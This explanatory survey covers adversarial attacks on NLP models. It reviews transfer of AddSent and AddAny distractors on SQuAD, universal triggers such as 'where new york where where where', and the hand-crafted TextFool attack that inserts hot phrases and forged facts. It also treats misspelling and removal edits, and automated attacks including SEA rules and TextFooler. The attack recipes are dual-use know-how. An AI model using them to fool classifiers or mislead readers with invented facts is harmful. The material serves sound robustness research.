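AddSent examples made for the single BiDAF network reduced the single Match-LSTM network to 32.7 F1, only about 5 points above the 27.3 it scored on examples made for Match-LSTM itself. AddAny strings transferred less well. Strings made for Match-LSTM reduced it to 7.6 F1, but strings made for BiDAF left it at 58.4, 13 points below its original 71.4.

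The other pairs are similar. When examples made for one model were tested on another, F1 averaged 36.1 with AddSent and 51.0 with AddAny across all twelve combinations. The AddSent examples therefore kept about nine-tenths of their effect, while the AddAny strings kept a little over a third.

Borrowed AddSent examples were also harder than the random distractors of AddOneSent, under which the same four models averaged 43.4. A sentence chosen because it fooled one model is therefore more likely than a random one to fool the others. The models share weaknesses to certain distractors, which AddSent's rules exploit. A search aimed at one model also exploits weaknesses specific to that model, which helps little against other models. The part of AddAny's effect that transfers may come mostly from the question's words, but the transfer results don't include AddCommon, which could have tested this.

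Strings made for the BiDAF ensemble are an exception. They reduced the single BiDAF network to 25.0, whereas strings made for the single network left the ensemble at 46.4. A string has to work on several versions of BiDAF to fool an ensemble, so it is more likely to work on another version.

Because the strings depend so much on their target, a ready-made set is a weaker test than a new search. Liu and colleagues used one set of 1,000 AddAny examples for all their models, and BERT-base scored 47.8 on it, compared with 5.9 when Nizar and Kobren ran the search on BERT-base itself. BERT-base scored about the same, 49.9, on Liu and colleagues' AddSent set. The weakness of ready-made AddAny sets may be one reason Hugging Face offers the AddSent and AddOneSent examples for download but lists no AddAny set.

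### When the search stops

AddAny's strings may transfer poorly partly because the search stops too soon. Nizar and Kobren considered an attacker who sees a model's answers but not its probabilities, and so cannot run AddAny directly on the model. The attacker first trains a copy by sending the original model Wikipedia paragraphs with nonsense questions made of random words from each paragraph, then training a second BERT-base model on the answers. The copy scored 83.6 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 89.9 for the original.

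AddAny reduced the copy's score to 9.7, but the same strings left the original model at 68.3. Most of the effect was lost even though the two models had the same design and the copy had learned from the original's answers. Nizar and Kobren compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. The search stops as soon as a wrong answer becomes the most probable, even if the correct one is a close second, so a model with slightly different probabilities may still answer correctly.

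They changed the stopping rule so that the search continues until each of the model's $k$ most probable answers has an F1 of 0. The copy's score hardly changed, at 10.9, but the original model's fell to 42.4. Much of the apparent difference between models therefore came from stopping the search at the first success. Jia and Liang's transfer results probably understate how far strings found on one model can lower another's score, at least when the attacker is willing to search longer.

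One of Nizar and Kobren's examples also shows that a model can take its answer from such a string. The question is which theatre was the best example of "Polish monumental theatre", and the string is "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main". The first eight words come from the question, and BERT-base answered with the last two, "land main".

Under the new stopping rule, strings found on the copy hurt the original model more than AddSent, which lowered its score to 53.2 without the crowdworkers' repairs. The two attacks also caused errors on largely different questions. Of the 818 questions that BERT-base had answered correctly, it failed on 424 with the strings and 356 with AddSent, including 222 that it failed under both attacks. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 185, so a question vulnerable to one attack is only somewhat more likely to be vulnerable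 to the other. A model's score under AddSent is therefore a poor guide to which of its correct answers would remain correct under a search for distracting strings.

### One string for many questions

AddAny searches for a new string for every question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single string that would work on all questions of one type. Their white-box attack uses the gradient to estimate which replacement words will help. It also aims for a particular wrong answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and counted as successful only if the model gave exactly that answer.

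A string found on one BiDAF network succeeded on 46.7% of the 478 "where" questions in SQuAD's development set. The same string succeeded on only 5.9% with a version of BiDAF that used word vectors from ELMo, a language model that adjusts each word's vector to its context. When Wallace and colleagues searched on two BiDAF networks at once, the new string succeeded on 30.7% with the ELMo version. They then deleted some of its words, leaving "where new york where where where", and the rate rose to 51.3%. They chose the deletions using the ELMo model, so this last figure doesn't measure transfer alone. Deleting any word made the string less effective against the original BiDAF network, so some words helped the attack on that network but hindered it on the ELMo version.

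The shortened string consists of the intended answer and repetitions of the question word. This fits the idea that models all tend to match a question with text that looks right for it. Wallace and colleagues found more direct evidence when they reduced every "where" question to "where?". The BiDAF network then answered "new york" every time.

Attackers still search for adversarial examples on one model and use them against another. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added short irrelevant texts to mathematics problems, using the language model DeepSeek V3 as a cheaper stand-in for the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek R1. With up to 20 attempts per problem, the search found texts that made V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved without them. About 114 of these altered problems (20%) also led R1 to a wrong answer.

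## Changing a classifier's label by inserting, altering and removing words

AddSent and AddAny only add text to the original passage. Bin Liang and colleagues designed an attack on text classifiers that also changes the existing text. A program first searches for the phrases that most influence the classifier, both across its training texts and in the text under attack. A person then uses those phrases to decide what to insert, misspell or remove.

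The attacker decides in advance what wrong category the classifier should assign, which is harder than causing any misclassification. The edited text must also look ordinary and still serve its purpose, such as advertising a product. No program checks either of these two conditions, so this attack, unlike AddAny, depends on the editor's skill. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, calls the attack "TextFool" and groups it with methods derived from the fast gradient sign method, but notes that people make the edits by hand.

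### Why the image method garbles text

The fast gradient sign method moves every number in an input by a small step, and an image changed this way is still an image. The character-level network takes each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, so after every number moves up or down by 0.1, the row no longer stands for any character. Turning the rows back into text means choosing a character for each one, presumably the one with the highest number.

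For a letter, this undoes the attack. The row for "c" has its 1 in third place. After the step, that number is still at least 0.9 and no other exceeds 0.1, so the row turns back into "c". But Zhang and colleagues encode a space as 70 zeros. After the step, some of these have become 0.1 and others −0.1, so the highest number belongs to a visible character, which replaces the space.

This would explain the unreadable motorcycle description, which begins with a few stray letters and continues "TheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". Every letter of the original words remains, but an "a", "b", "c" or "e" has replaced each space between them. The choice of letters also fits, because the method raises many of the zeros by the same amount. They tie for the highest number, and a program that takes the first of them will usually pick a letter near the start of the alphabet.

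A larger step would only damage the letters as well, so Liang and colleagues dropped the step and used the gradient only to find which parts of a text matter.

### Finding influential phrases with the gradient

The white-box search starts with the gradient of the loss for each training text. For the character-level network, that is 1,014 × 70 = 70,980 values, one for each number in the input. If $x_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the row for character $i$, and $J(F, x, c)$ is the loss of network $F$ on text $x$ with correct category $c$, the influence of that character is

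$$g_i = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial J(F, x, c)}{\partial x_{ik}} \right|$$

This search uses the size of each value and ignores its sign, the reverse of the fast gradient sign method. A high $g_i$ shows that the loss would change quickly if the character changed, but not whether it would rise or fall.

The program then works up from characters to phrases:

1. It marks the 50 characters with the highest influence as "hot". DBpedia texts average 300 characters, according to *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), so this is about a sixth of a typical text.
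2. A word with at least three hot characters becomes a hot word.
3. Neighbouring hot words form a hot phrase. A hot word with no hot neighbour counts as a phrase by itself.
4. The program sorts the hot phrases from all training texts by category and counts them. The most frequent ones in each category are its hot training phrases, or HTPs.

For the Building category, the top HTP was "historic", with 7,279 occurrences, followed by "building" (4,954), "church" (3,978), "Register" (3,418) and "located" (2,604). "Register" presumably comes from the National Register of Historic Places, the official American list of protected sites. The category has 40,000 training texts, so "historic" was influential in up to 18% of them.

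The same list has "is a" in eighth place and "is" in tenth. These phrases hardly distinguish buildings from anything else and probably rank so high because they occur in almost every article. "Is" also doesn't fit the published rule, since a two-letter word cannot contain three hot characters. Perhaps the program counted the spaces around a word or used a looser rule than the one in the paper. Liang and colleagues chose the threshold of 50 characters by trial and don't report results for other values.

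The search is simpler on the word-level network. Each word already has its own vector, so the program looks for the vectors with the largest gradient values and skips the steps from characters to words.

HTPs help in choosing what to insert. To find where to insert it, the program runs the same search on the text under attack and marks its hot phrases, which Liang and colleagues call hot sample phrases (HSPs). In an article about Uganda's stock exchange, one HSP was "principal stock exchange of Uganda. It was founded". The phrase spans two sentences because the program joins neighbouring words without regard to grammar.

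### Finding them by blanking out words

The black-box search needs no gradient. It replaces one word of the text with the same number of spaces, runs the classifier, and records how far the confidence has moved. If $p_c(x)$ is the confidence in the original label $c$ and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, the drop is

$$\Delta_i = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{-i})$$

Liang and colleagues demonstrated this on a 70-word article about *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, a British television series about the abdication of Edward VIII. The character-level network had labelled it Film with 95.5% confidence. Blanking out each word in turn produced 70 test versions, and they reported the results for these five:

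| Word blanked out | Confidence in Film | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | |
| "Edward" (first word) | 98.2% | +2.7 |
| "&" (first occurrence) | 97.8% | +2.3 |
| "British" | 68.6% | −26.9 |
| "television" | 53.3% | −42.2 |
| "Simpson" (last word) | 97.8% | +2.3 |

Of the 70 words, "Television" and "British" caused the largest drops in confidence when blanked out, so they are the HSPs. Blanking out the names slightly raised the network's confidence in the label Film, so the names must have counted a little against it.

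Replacing a word with spaces keeps the rest of the text in place. In Zhang and colleagues' encoding, the blanked word becomes rows of zeros, and every other character stays where it was. Deleting the word would shift part of the text, which matters because the network's later layers give different weights to different positions. When Liang and colleagues deleted "British", the confidence fell to 60.5%, 8.1 points lower than when they blanked it out. The shift probably accounts for most of that difference. A word-level network that splits text at spaces would receive the same input either way, but a black-box attacker doesn't know which kind of network is being attacked, so the procedure is the same for both.

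To find HTPs this way, the program blanks out words in all the training texts, keeps only the most influential word from each text, and counts these words by category. A 300-character text has about 50 words, so the 560,000 DBpedia texts require roughly 28 million queries. An attacker can then reuse a category's HTPs on any number of texts, whereas AddAny has to start afresh on every question.

The two searches found mostly the same HTPs, with an overlap of about 80%. These are the top ten for CR, the dataset of product reviews:

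| | Gradient search | Blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | great, easy, good, excellent, best, nice, not, love, awesome, pleased | great, easy, good, excellent, and, best, love, nice, no, well |
| Negative | not, problem, no, problems, slow, too, annoying, flaw, useless, little | not, 't, problem, little, no, bit, annoying, flaw, problems, slow |

Each search also missed words that worked in attacks. Only the gradient search found "disappointed" and "terrible" for negative product reviews, and only blanking found "beautiful" and "charming" for positive movie reviews. For a particular text, the two searches often found the same HSPs, and Liang and colleagues report that blanking can find every phrase used in their published examples. An attacker without access to the network's internals is therefore at little disadvantage when searching for phrases.

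The search ranks words by their influence on the classifier, so a person still has to choose the ones that push it towards the intended label. "Not" is seventh on the gradient list for positive reviews, and "no" is ninth on the other list. These words may come from praise such as "no problems", or they may rank high because they count against the positive label. Either way, an attacker who wants a bad review to look positive would do better to insert "awesome".

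### Inserting a phrase, a fact or an invented fact

In the second stage, the editor rather than an algorithm turns a text and a list of phrases into a finished attack. The searches and a few fixed sources only narrow down the editor's options.

| Edit | What the attacker starts from | What the attacker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | HTPs of the wrong category, and HSPs as places to put them | Which phrases to use and how to word the text around them |
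| Modification | HSPs, a collection of common misspellings, and look-alike characters | Which word to alter and whether readers will notice |
| Removal | HSPs | Whether the text can do without a word |

The simplest insertion is a single HTP. The network labelled an article on Uganda's stock exchange as Company with 99.7% confidence. The article describes the exchange as the principal one in the country. Liang and colleagues inserted "historic" before "principal", and the label changed to Building with 88.6% confidence, even though the rest of the article refers to bonds, trading and the central bank. The altered sentence is still grammatical, but "historic" is a questionable description of an exchange that dates from 1997 and opened with one listing.

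Most texts need more than one HTP, and scattering them would make a text hard to read. Liang and colleagues borrowed a solution from natural-language watermarking, which hides a mark of ownership in a text through small changes of wording. Some watermarks are phrases that add nothing essential or give background the reader may already know. An attacker can pack several HTPs into such a phrase.

The inserted phrase can even be true, and a human editor could add it without meaning to fool anyone. An article about *Hot Issue*, a record by the South Korean band Big Bang, mentions their record label, YG Entertainment. Liang and colleagues searched the web for the label's name with various HTPs of the Company category. They found a fact on Wikipedia that contained three of these HTPs and inserted it after the name: "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea". The classifier's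 output went from 99.9% Album to 94.0% Company.

If no suitable fact exists, the attacker makes one up, which Liang and colleagues call a forged fact. They inserted the sentence "Lionceau has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe" into an article about the APM 20 Lionceau, a light aircraft. "American", "romantic", "movie" and "directed by" are all HTPs of the Film category. The insertion changed the network's classification from Means of Transportation, with 99.9% confidence, to Film, with 90.2% confidence.

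Their guidelines for forging facts were to build on something real, such as the director Cameron Crowe, and to discard any claim that a web search could disprove. The second guideline makes the false claims harder to catch. AddSent's distractors usually concern people and events outside the passage, whereas a forged fact misinforms the reader about the article's own subject.

Inserting HTPs closely resembles the good word attack on spam filters, which adds words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to add at least 30 words to get half of the blocked spam through, whereas adding "historic" alone changed the label of the stock exchange example. The comparison is loose, since Lowd and Meek measured results over many messages and "historic" is one hand-picked example. Adding words remains one of the more effective attacks on spam filters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial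 Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes a test in which adding or substituting words lowered the filters' accuracy much more than disguising words did.

### Misspelling a word in the right direction

To alter a word, Liang and colleagues replaced it with a common misspelling from an existing collection or swapped a character for one that looks similar, such as the letter "l" for the digit "1". The gradient can help choose among the misspellings, and this time its sign matters, because a good misspelling should raise the loss for the correct category and lower the loss for the category the attacker wants.

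Their example is an article about the 1939 comedy *Maisie*, in which they changed "film" to "flim". In the network's input, each of the two altered letters changes two numbers. The number for the old letter falls from 1 to 0 and the number for the new letter rises from 0 to 1. The gradient gives an estimate of the effect on the loss:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{\text{new}}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{\text{old}}}$$

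For the second letter of the word, the gradient of the Film loss is −0.01913 for "i" and 0.00707 for "l". Replacing "i" with "l" should therefore raise that loss by 0.00707 + 0.01913, or about 0.026. The published gradients give these estimates for both letters:

| Change | Estimated change in Film loss | Estimated change in Company loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second letter, "i" to "l" | +0.026 | −6.33 |
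| Third letter, "l" to "i" | +0.046 | −11.13 |
| Both | +0.073 | −17.46 |

The signs are all right for an attack that aims at Company, but the sizes are inaccurate. In the paper's list of results, the matching example went from 99.6% Film to 99.0% Company. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the confidence, the Film loss rose from 0.004 to at least 4.6, more than 60 times the estimated increase. The gradient is very small where the network is almost certain, and replacing a whole letter goes far beyond the range in which the gradient predicts accurately. The gradient can help pick a promising misspelling, but the attacker has to run the classifier to see whether the label changes. A black-box attacker can skip the gradient and try each misspelling.

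One misspelling near the beginning of the *Maisie* article changed its label, even though the text still calls *Maisie* the first of ten "films" and still has the title "Maisie (film)" at the end. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that a character-level network might learn to handle misspellings naturally, but this one learned from Wikipedia summaries, which probably contain few of them.

The 2019 survey points out that a spelling checker could correct deliberate misspellings before the text reaches the network. It would not catch an inserted fact that is spelled correctly, such as a sentence about Cameron Crowe.

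### Removing words, and combining all three edits

Removing a whole HSP usually damages the meaning, so Liang and colleagues removed only words they considered inessential, such as some adjectives and adverbs. In the article on *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, they deleted "British" from "seven-part British television series", which lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the label. Deleting "television" might well have lowered the confidence more, but readers would no longer have known what kind of series it was. Removal is mainly useful for weakening the original label so that the attacker needs fewer insertions and misspellings.

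An article about parkways in the Old Harbor area of Boston needed all three kinds of edit. The network labelled it Building with 83.7% confidence, and the attackers wanted Means of Transportation. They made three changes:

- They removed an HSP, evidently "historic" from "three historic roads". This alone lowered the confidence in Building by 27.3 points.
- They inserted the forged fact "Some exhibitions of Navy aircrafts were held here." Its effect alone was 17.5 points.
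- They changed "Castle Island" to "Cast1e Island", with the digit "1" in place of the "l". This alone took off 10.1 points.

None of these edits changed the label alone, but together they did, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The three separate drops add up to 54.9 points, which would have left Building at 28.8%. Liang and colleagues report the final confidence in Means of Transportation as 95.7% with the example and 88.7% in the list of results, so Building had at most 11.3%. The softmax function explains part of this. When a network is very confident, an edit can change the raw scores substantially but the confidence only slightly, and the next edit then has a larger effect.

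In this example, Liang and colleagues insert the forged fact between the sentence that introduces the parkways and the next one, which begins "They are part of the Boston parkway system". The insertion changes the apparent meaning of the original text, because "They" now seems to refer to the exhibitions or the aircraft, though a reader can still work out what the article is about. AddSent avoids this problem by putting its sentence at the end.

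### Reviews and opinions

The word-level network classifies reviews and opinions, where it is harder to add or remove words without changing the correct label. Adding a sentence of praise can change whether a review is positive, whereas a description of an aircraft still describes an aircraft after a sentence about a film is added. Liang and colleagues showed one example of each of four types of edit.

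| Dataset | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Insert "boring" in "last summer" | 97.8% Positive | 90.2% Negative |
| CR | Insert a clause containing "awesome" and "amazing" | 99.7% Negative | 87.3% Positive |
| CR | Replace "different from" with "not" | 83.9% Positive | 92.0% Negative |
| MPQA | Remove a phrase containing "promotion" | 87.8% Objective | 69.3% Subjective |

The first review praises *Spider-Man* as better than any blockbuster of the previous summer. After the edit, it refers to "last boring summer", which is clumsy but doesn't criticise the film. Because Kim's network keeps only each filter's highest value, "boring" can affect the result even when it describes the summer.

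In the second example, a reviewer complaining about a music player says that it suits casual listeners. The inserted clause adds that these listeners "might think the design is awesome and amazing". The review is arguably still negative, because the reviewer attributes the praise to other people, but it is less negative than before.

The third edit is the cleanest of the four because it doesn't change the meaning. The review mentions songs whose composer "is different from" the artist, and the edited version says the composer "is not" the artist. "Not" was the top HTP for negative reviews in both searches, and adding it here was enough to change a favourable review's label to negative.

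The MPQA example removes one item from a long list of political aims, which loses some of the content. It is also unusual for the dataset, since most MPQA texts are too short to contain anything dispensable. These four examples show that each kind of edit can work on the word-level network, but Liang and colleagues didn't report a larger set of results for this network.

### The 26 crafted texts

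The main evaluation used only DBpedia, because it was the only dataset with more than two categories. Liang and colleagues picked a random text that the network had labelled Means of Transportation and edited it 13 times, to get it labelled as each of the other categories. They then picked one random text from each of those 13 categories and edited it to get it labelled as one wrong category. This produced 26 successful attacks on 14 original texts.

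On average, an attack took 2.5 inserted HTPs, 1.0 modified HSPs and 0.6 removed HSPs. The network's average confidence had been 98.1% in the original label, and it was 84.7% in the new one. The two halves of the evaluation differ considerably, however, as averages calculated from the individual results show:

| | One text, 13 target categories | 13 texts, one target each | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
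| Inserted HTPs | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Modified HSPs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Removed HSPs | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Final confidence in the target | 80.3% | 89.0% | 84.7% |

Reaching every category from one text took more than twice as many changes per attack as the attacks on the other 13 texts, and the network was less confident in the results. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the target categories for those 13 texts. Choosing categories that looked easy to reach would explain the difference, though the first text may also have been unusually hard to push into other categories. The first column is the better guide for an attacker who needs one particular wrong label, but it is weak evidence about texts in general because all 13 of its attacks start from the same text.

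Insertion was the most common edit, used in 24 of the 26 attacks and on its own in six. Ten attacks combined all three kinds of edit. A single change was enough in four cases: an inserted HTP in two, a misspelling in the *Maisie* article, and a removal in the fourth. The removal result is surprising because removal alone usually achieves little. The network's initial confidence was 84.6%, one of the lowest values in the set, and after the removal it classified the text as Means of Transportation with 94.2% confidence.

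These figures count phrases rather than words, which makes the edits look smaller than they are. The invented sentence about the Lionceau adds twelve words to the article but counts as four HTPs. In a test, 23 students classified edited texts about as accurately as unedited ones, so edits of this size at least seem to leave the category recognisable.

### Time, access and the missing success rate

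Finding the HTPs for all 14 DBpedia categories took 116 hours on a desktop computer with the gradient search and 107 hours with the black-box search, or about eight hours per category with either. The black-box search was faster even though it runs the network dozens of times on each text, while the gradient search needs only one gradient calculation. The gradient program was probably inefficient, so these times are weak evidence of which search inherently needs less computation. On the three small datasets, the search took minutes.

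After that, each edited text took about 15 minutes to craft. A spammer with one message to deliver can spare that time, but researchers testing a classifier need many edited texts. Crafting 1,000, the number of questions Jia and Liang used for AddSent, would take about 250 hours of skilled work. Liang and colleagues left automatic crafting for future research, and others soon took it up.

In the black-box version, the attacker still needs the training texts and their labels to find HTPs, and the classifier's confidence scores for both searches. Similar texts might replace the training set, and for DBpedia anyone could collect them from Wikipedia. The scores are harder to replace. In the *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* article, even blanking out "television" left Film at 53.3%, so the label was still Film in all 70 test versions. An attacker who saw only labels would have learned nothing about which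 words mattered. Lowd and Meek's spammer saw only labels. Liang and colleagues suggested training a substitute model and attacking that, as Nizar and Kobren later did with a reading comprehension model.

The largest gap in Liang and colleagues' evaluation is the lack of a success rate. Jia and Liang reported a score over 1,000 questions, including those on which AddSent failed. Liang and colleagues reported 26 successes and no failures, without stating whether they ever gave up on a text. They chose the original texts at random, so if they attacked every text they drew and succeeded each time, the true success rate is probably above 80%. A lower rate would produce 14 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. If they replaced texts that proved too difficult, the 26 cases show only that such attacks are possible.

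In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a movie-review classifier that was 93.8% accurate, and counted the failures. The workers saw each word coloured by how much the classifier's confidence changed when a program replaced that word with an unknown token, which is close to Liang and colleagues' blanking method. They could only replace single words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw the classifier's new confidence after every attempt and had to make at least 15 attempts per review.

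The workers changed the label of 48.8% of the 170 reviews. Successful attacks took an average of 10.9 queries, but the work took about 28 minutes per review. In a practice round without the rules about meaning and grammar, the success rate had been 86%. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowdworkers when following the rules.

When Mozes and colleagues asked other people to rate the edited reviews, only 58% of those that had fooled the classifier still expressed the original sentiment. Valid attacks therefore succeeded on about 28% of the reviews. Liang and colleagues might have done better under the same conditions because they could also insert text, which was their most useful edit. They also attacked older networks, and most of their texts were encyclopedia articles, whose category is hard to change by accident. But their 26 successes don't show how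 often a careful editor would fail.

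## Rules that replace words automatically

Liang and colleagues needed about 15 minutes of skilled work per text, which is too slow for a whole test set. Later attacks use a program to edit the text, and most only replace words because inserting a believable fact requires a person. In July 2017, three months after Liang and colleagues posted their paper, Samanta and Mehta automated all three kinds of edit in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*.

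### Choosing the edit by part of speech

Their program ranks the words of a text by how much each one contributes to the classifier's label. In principle, a word's contribution is the drop in the label's probability when the word is missing. To save time on long reviews, Samanta and Mehta estimated it from the gradient, so the attack is white-box. The program then works down the ranking:

1. If the word is an adverb with a high contribution, the program removes it, since a sentence usually stays grammatical without its adverbs.
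2. Otherwise, it picks the candidate word that counts most against the label. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, it inserts the candidate in front.
3. In all other cases, it replaces the original word with the candidate.

The attack stops as soon as the label changes. The candidate words include synonyms and misspellings that are also real words, such as "god" for "good", which a spelling checker would miss. For film reviews, they also include genre keywords. "Hilarious" is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a horror film, and a classifier that ignores genre treats it as praise in both. Adding it to a bad review of a horror film could therefore change the label even though the review is still negative.

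Samanta and Mehta attacked a convolutional network that correctly classified 74.5% of reviews from the film site IMDB. When their program used genre keywords, it changed the network's label for 90.6% of the test reviews, and accuracy fell to 32.6%. Without the keywords, it changed 42.8% of the labels, and accuracy fell to 57.3%. Accuracy did not fall further, probably because the program tries to change whatever label the network gives, right or wrong, and so corrects some of the network's mistakes. If it had changed right and wrong labels equally often, accuracy with genre keywords would have been about 30%.

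They also wrote an automatic version of Liang and colleagues' attack, which changed the label of only 0.64% of the reviews. They found the description of the original attack unclear and warned that their version might not match it. Their version also had no human editor to look up facts or write new clauses, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the attack works when done by hand.

The automatic edits were often bad. In a favourable review of a vampire film, "a real winner" became "a real whiner", which turns praise into a complaint. Samanta and Mehta checked whether the edits preserved meaning with a similarity score from the language toolkit spaCy, and the score averaged 0.92 out of 1. A long review keeps most of its words, so one edit that reverses the meaning barely lowers the score.

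### Replacement rules taken from paraphrases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for single replacements that cause errors in many texts. They were testing for oversensitivity, which requires paraphrases, and Jia and Liang had judged automatic paraphrasing too unreliable. Ribeiro and colleagues produced theirs by translating sentences into Portuguese and French and back again. They scored a paraphrase $x'$ of a sentence $x$ as

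$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

where $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the round trip turns $x$ into $x'$. A sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability thinly among them. Dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes the scores of different sentences comparable. Crowdworkers judged a sample of pairs, and from their answers Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold for "same meaning" at 0.0008.

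A semantically equivalent adversary is a paraphrase that passes the threshold and changes the model's output. The program turns these adversaries into rules in three steps.

If the model answers "What color is it?" correctly but fails on "Which color is it?", the program extracts the smallest change between them as the rule *What → Which*. It also proposes narrower rules that include the next word, *What color → Which color*, or its part of speech, *What NOUN → Which NOUN*.

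The program keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it produces have the same meaning as the originals. It drops *What → Which*, for example, because that rule also produces "Which is he doing?"

**Selection.** From the remaining rules, the program looks for a small set $R$ that maximises

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R} \; S(x, r(x)) \cdot \mathrm{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

Here $r(x)$ is the sentence after applying rule $r$, and SEA is 1 if the rule produces a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 otherwise. Because of the inner maximum, each sentence counts only once, so a second rule that succeeds on the same sentences adds almost nothing. Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, so the program repeatedly picks the rule that adds the most to the total, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. A person then reviews the chosen rules and rejects any that change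 the meaning.

The table shows some of the rules for BiDAF on SQuAD and for fastText, a simple classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on film reviews. The last column gives the share of previously correct predictions that became wrong.

| Model | Rule | Example after the change | Predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | ? → ?? | "How long is the Rhine??" | 3% |
| BiDAF | What is → What's (and similar verbs) | "What's the NASUWT?" | 2% |
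| BiDAF | What VERB → So what VERB | "So what is a new trend in teaching?" | 2% |
| BiDAF | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879?" | 1% |
| fastText | is → was | "Ray Charles was legendary." | 4% |
| fastText | movie → film | "This is not film making." | 2% |
| fastText | film → movie | "Excellent movie." | 1% |

Adding the second question mark changed BiDAF's answer for the length of the Rhine from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". Under the last two rules, changing the word to "film" made fastText label some negative reviews positive, and changing it to "movie" made it label some positive reviews negative, so fastText had evidently learned to treat "film" as the more favourable word.

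Each rule alone changes few correct predictions, but a set of rules changes more. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules for the sentiment classifier and then vet 20 of the program's rules. The participants' rules changed 3.3% of the correct predictions, while the first ten of the program's rules that each person accepted changed 10.9%. Vetting the program's rules took less than half as long as writing rules.

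The vetting mattered more for a model that answers questions about images, where participants accepted an average of only 8.7 of the 20 rules, compared with 17.3 for sentiment. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", a change that the translation score had not penalised enough. This attack therefore still needs people to check that meaning is preserved, but they check a short list of rules instead of every text.

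### Rules for swapping and deleting letters

Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, also wanted rules that apply to any text, but theirs introduce spelling mistakes. What they call a universal rule is an ordered list of up to 30 instructions, each of one kind:

- Swap two given letters, so that "rock" becomes "rcok".
- Delete the second of two given letters, so that "Woody" becomes "Wody".
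- Insert a third letter after two given ones, so that "film" becomes "filam".

The program goes through the list and applies each instruction whose letters appear in the text, making up to five edits. It finds good lists by an evolutionary search, which combines random instructions into lists, records how often the lists change a classifier's label, and replaces the instructions that succeed least or rarely match the text. After 100 generations, the best list changed one convolutional network's label for 38.67% of movie reviews and another's for just over 20%. A random search reached 9.29% on the first network.

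Finding a list of rules requires the classifier's output on every trial, although Li and colleagues describe the rules as needing no information about the model. Their description is true only of applying a finished list. They also appear to have scored the lists on the same reviews they used in the search, so the success rate on new reviews may be lower.

The letter rules changed far more labels than any one of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules, partly because they make as many as five edits. Another reason is probably that a word-level network has no vector for "rcok" and treats it as an unknown word, so each misspelling works much like removing a word. Only the limit on the number of edits protects the meaning. A spelling checker would undo many of the edits but leave "What's" and "was" alone.

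### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, went back to searching for the best edits to each text. Their attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms and is black-box, though it needs the classifier's confidence scores. (It is a different attack from the "TextFool" of Liang and colleagues.)

The program deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the model's confidence in the correct label drops. Liang and colleagues' black-box search also ranks words by this drop, but blanks them out instead of deleting them. If deleting a word changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score, which moves it up the ranking. It then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

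For the most important word, the program lists up to 50 substitutes whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. It measures similarity with the vectors from *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, which place synonyms close together and opposites far apart, unlike the GloVe vectors in AddSent.

**Filtering.** Each substitute must have the same part of speech as the original word. The program also compares the sentence before and after the substitution using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that represents a whole sentence as a vector, and discards the substitute if the similarity is below a set threshold.

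If any remaining substitutes change the model's predicted label, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and the attack ends. If none do, it keeps the substitute that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

A negative review in the MR dataset says that the characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and a recurrent network then labelled the review positive.

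Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Kim's convolutional network and of BERT-base before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Average words | Kim's network | BERT | Words changed (BERT) | Queries per text (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, one-sentence film reviews | 20 | 78.0 → 2.8 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News, topics | 43 | 91.5 → 1.5 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 22.0% | 357 |
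| Yelp, business reviews | 152 | 93.8 → 1.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 215 | 89.2 → 0.0 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 6.1% | 1,134 |
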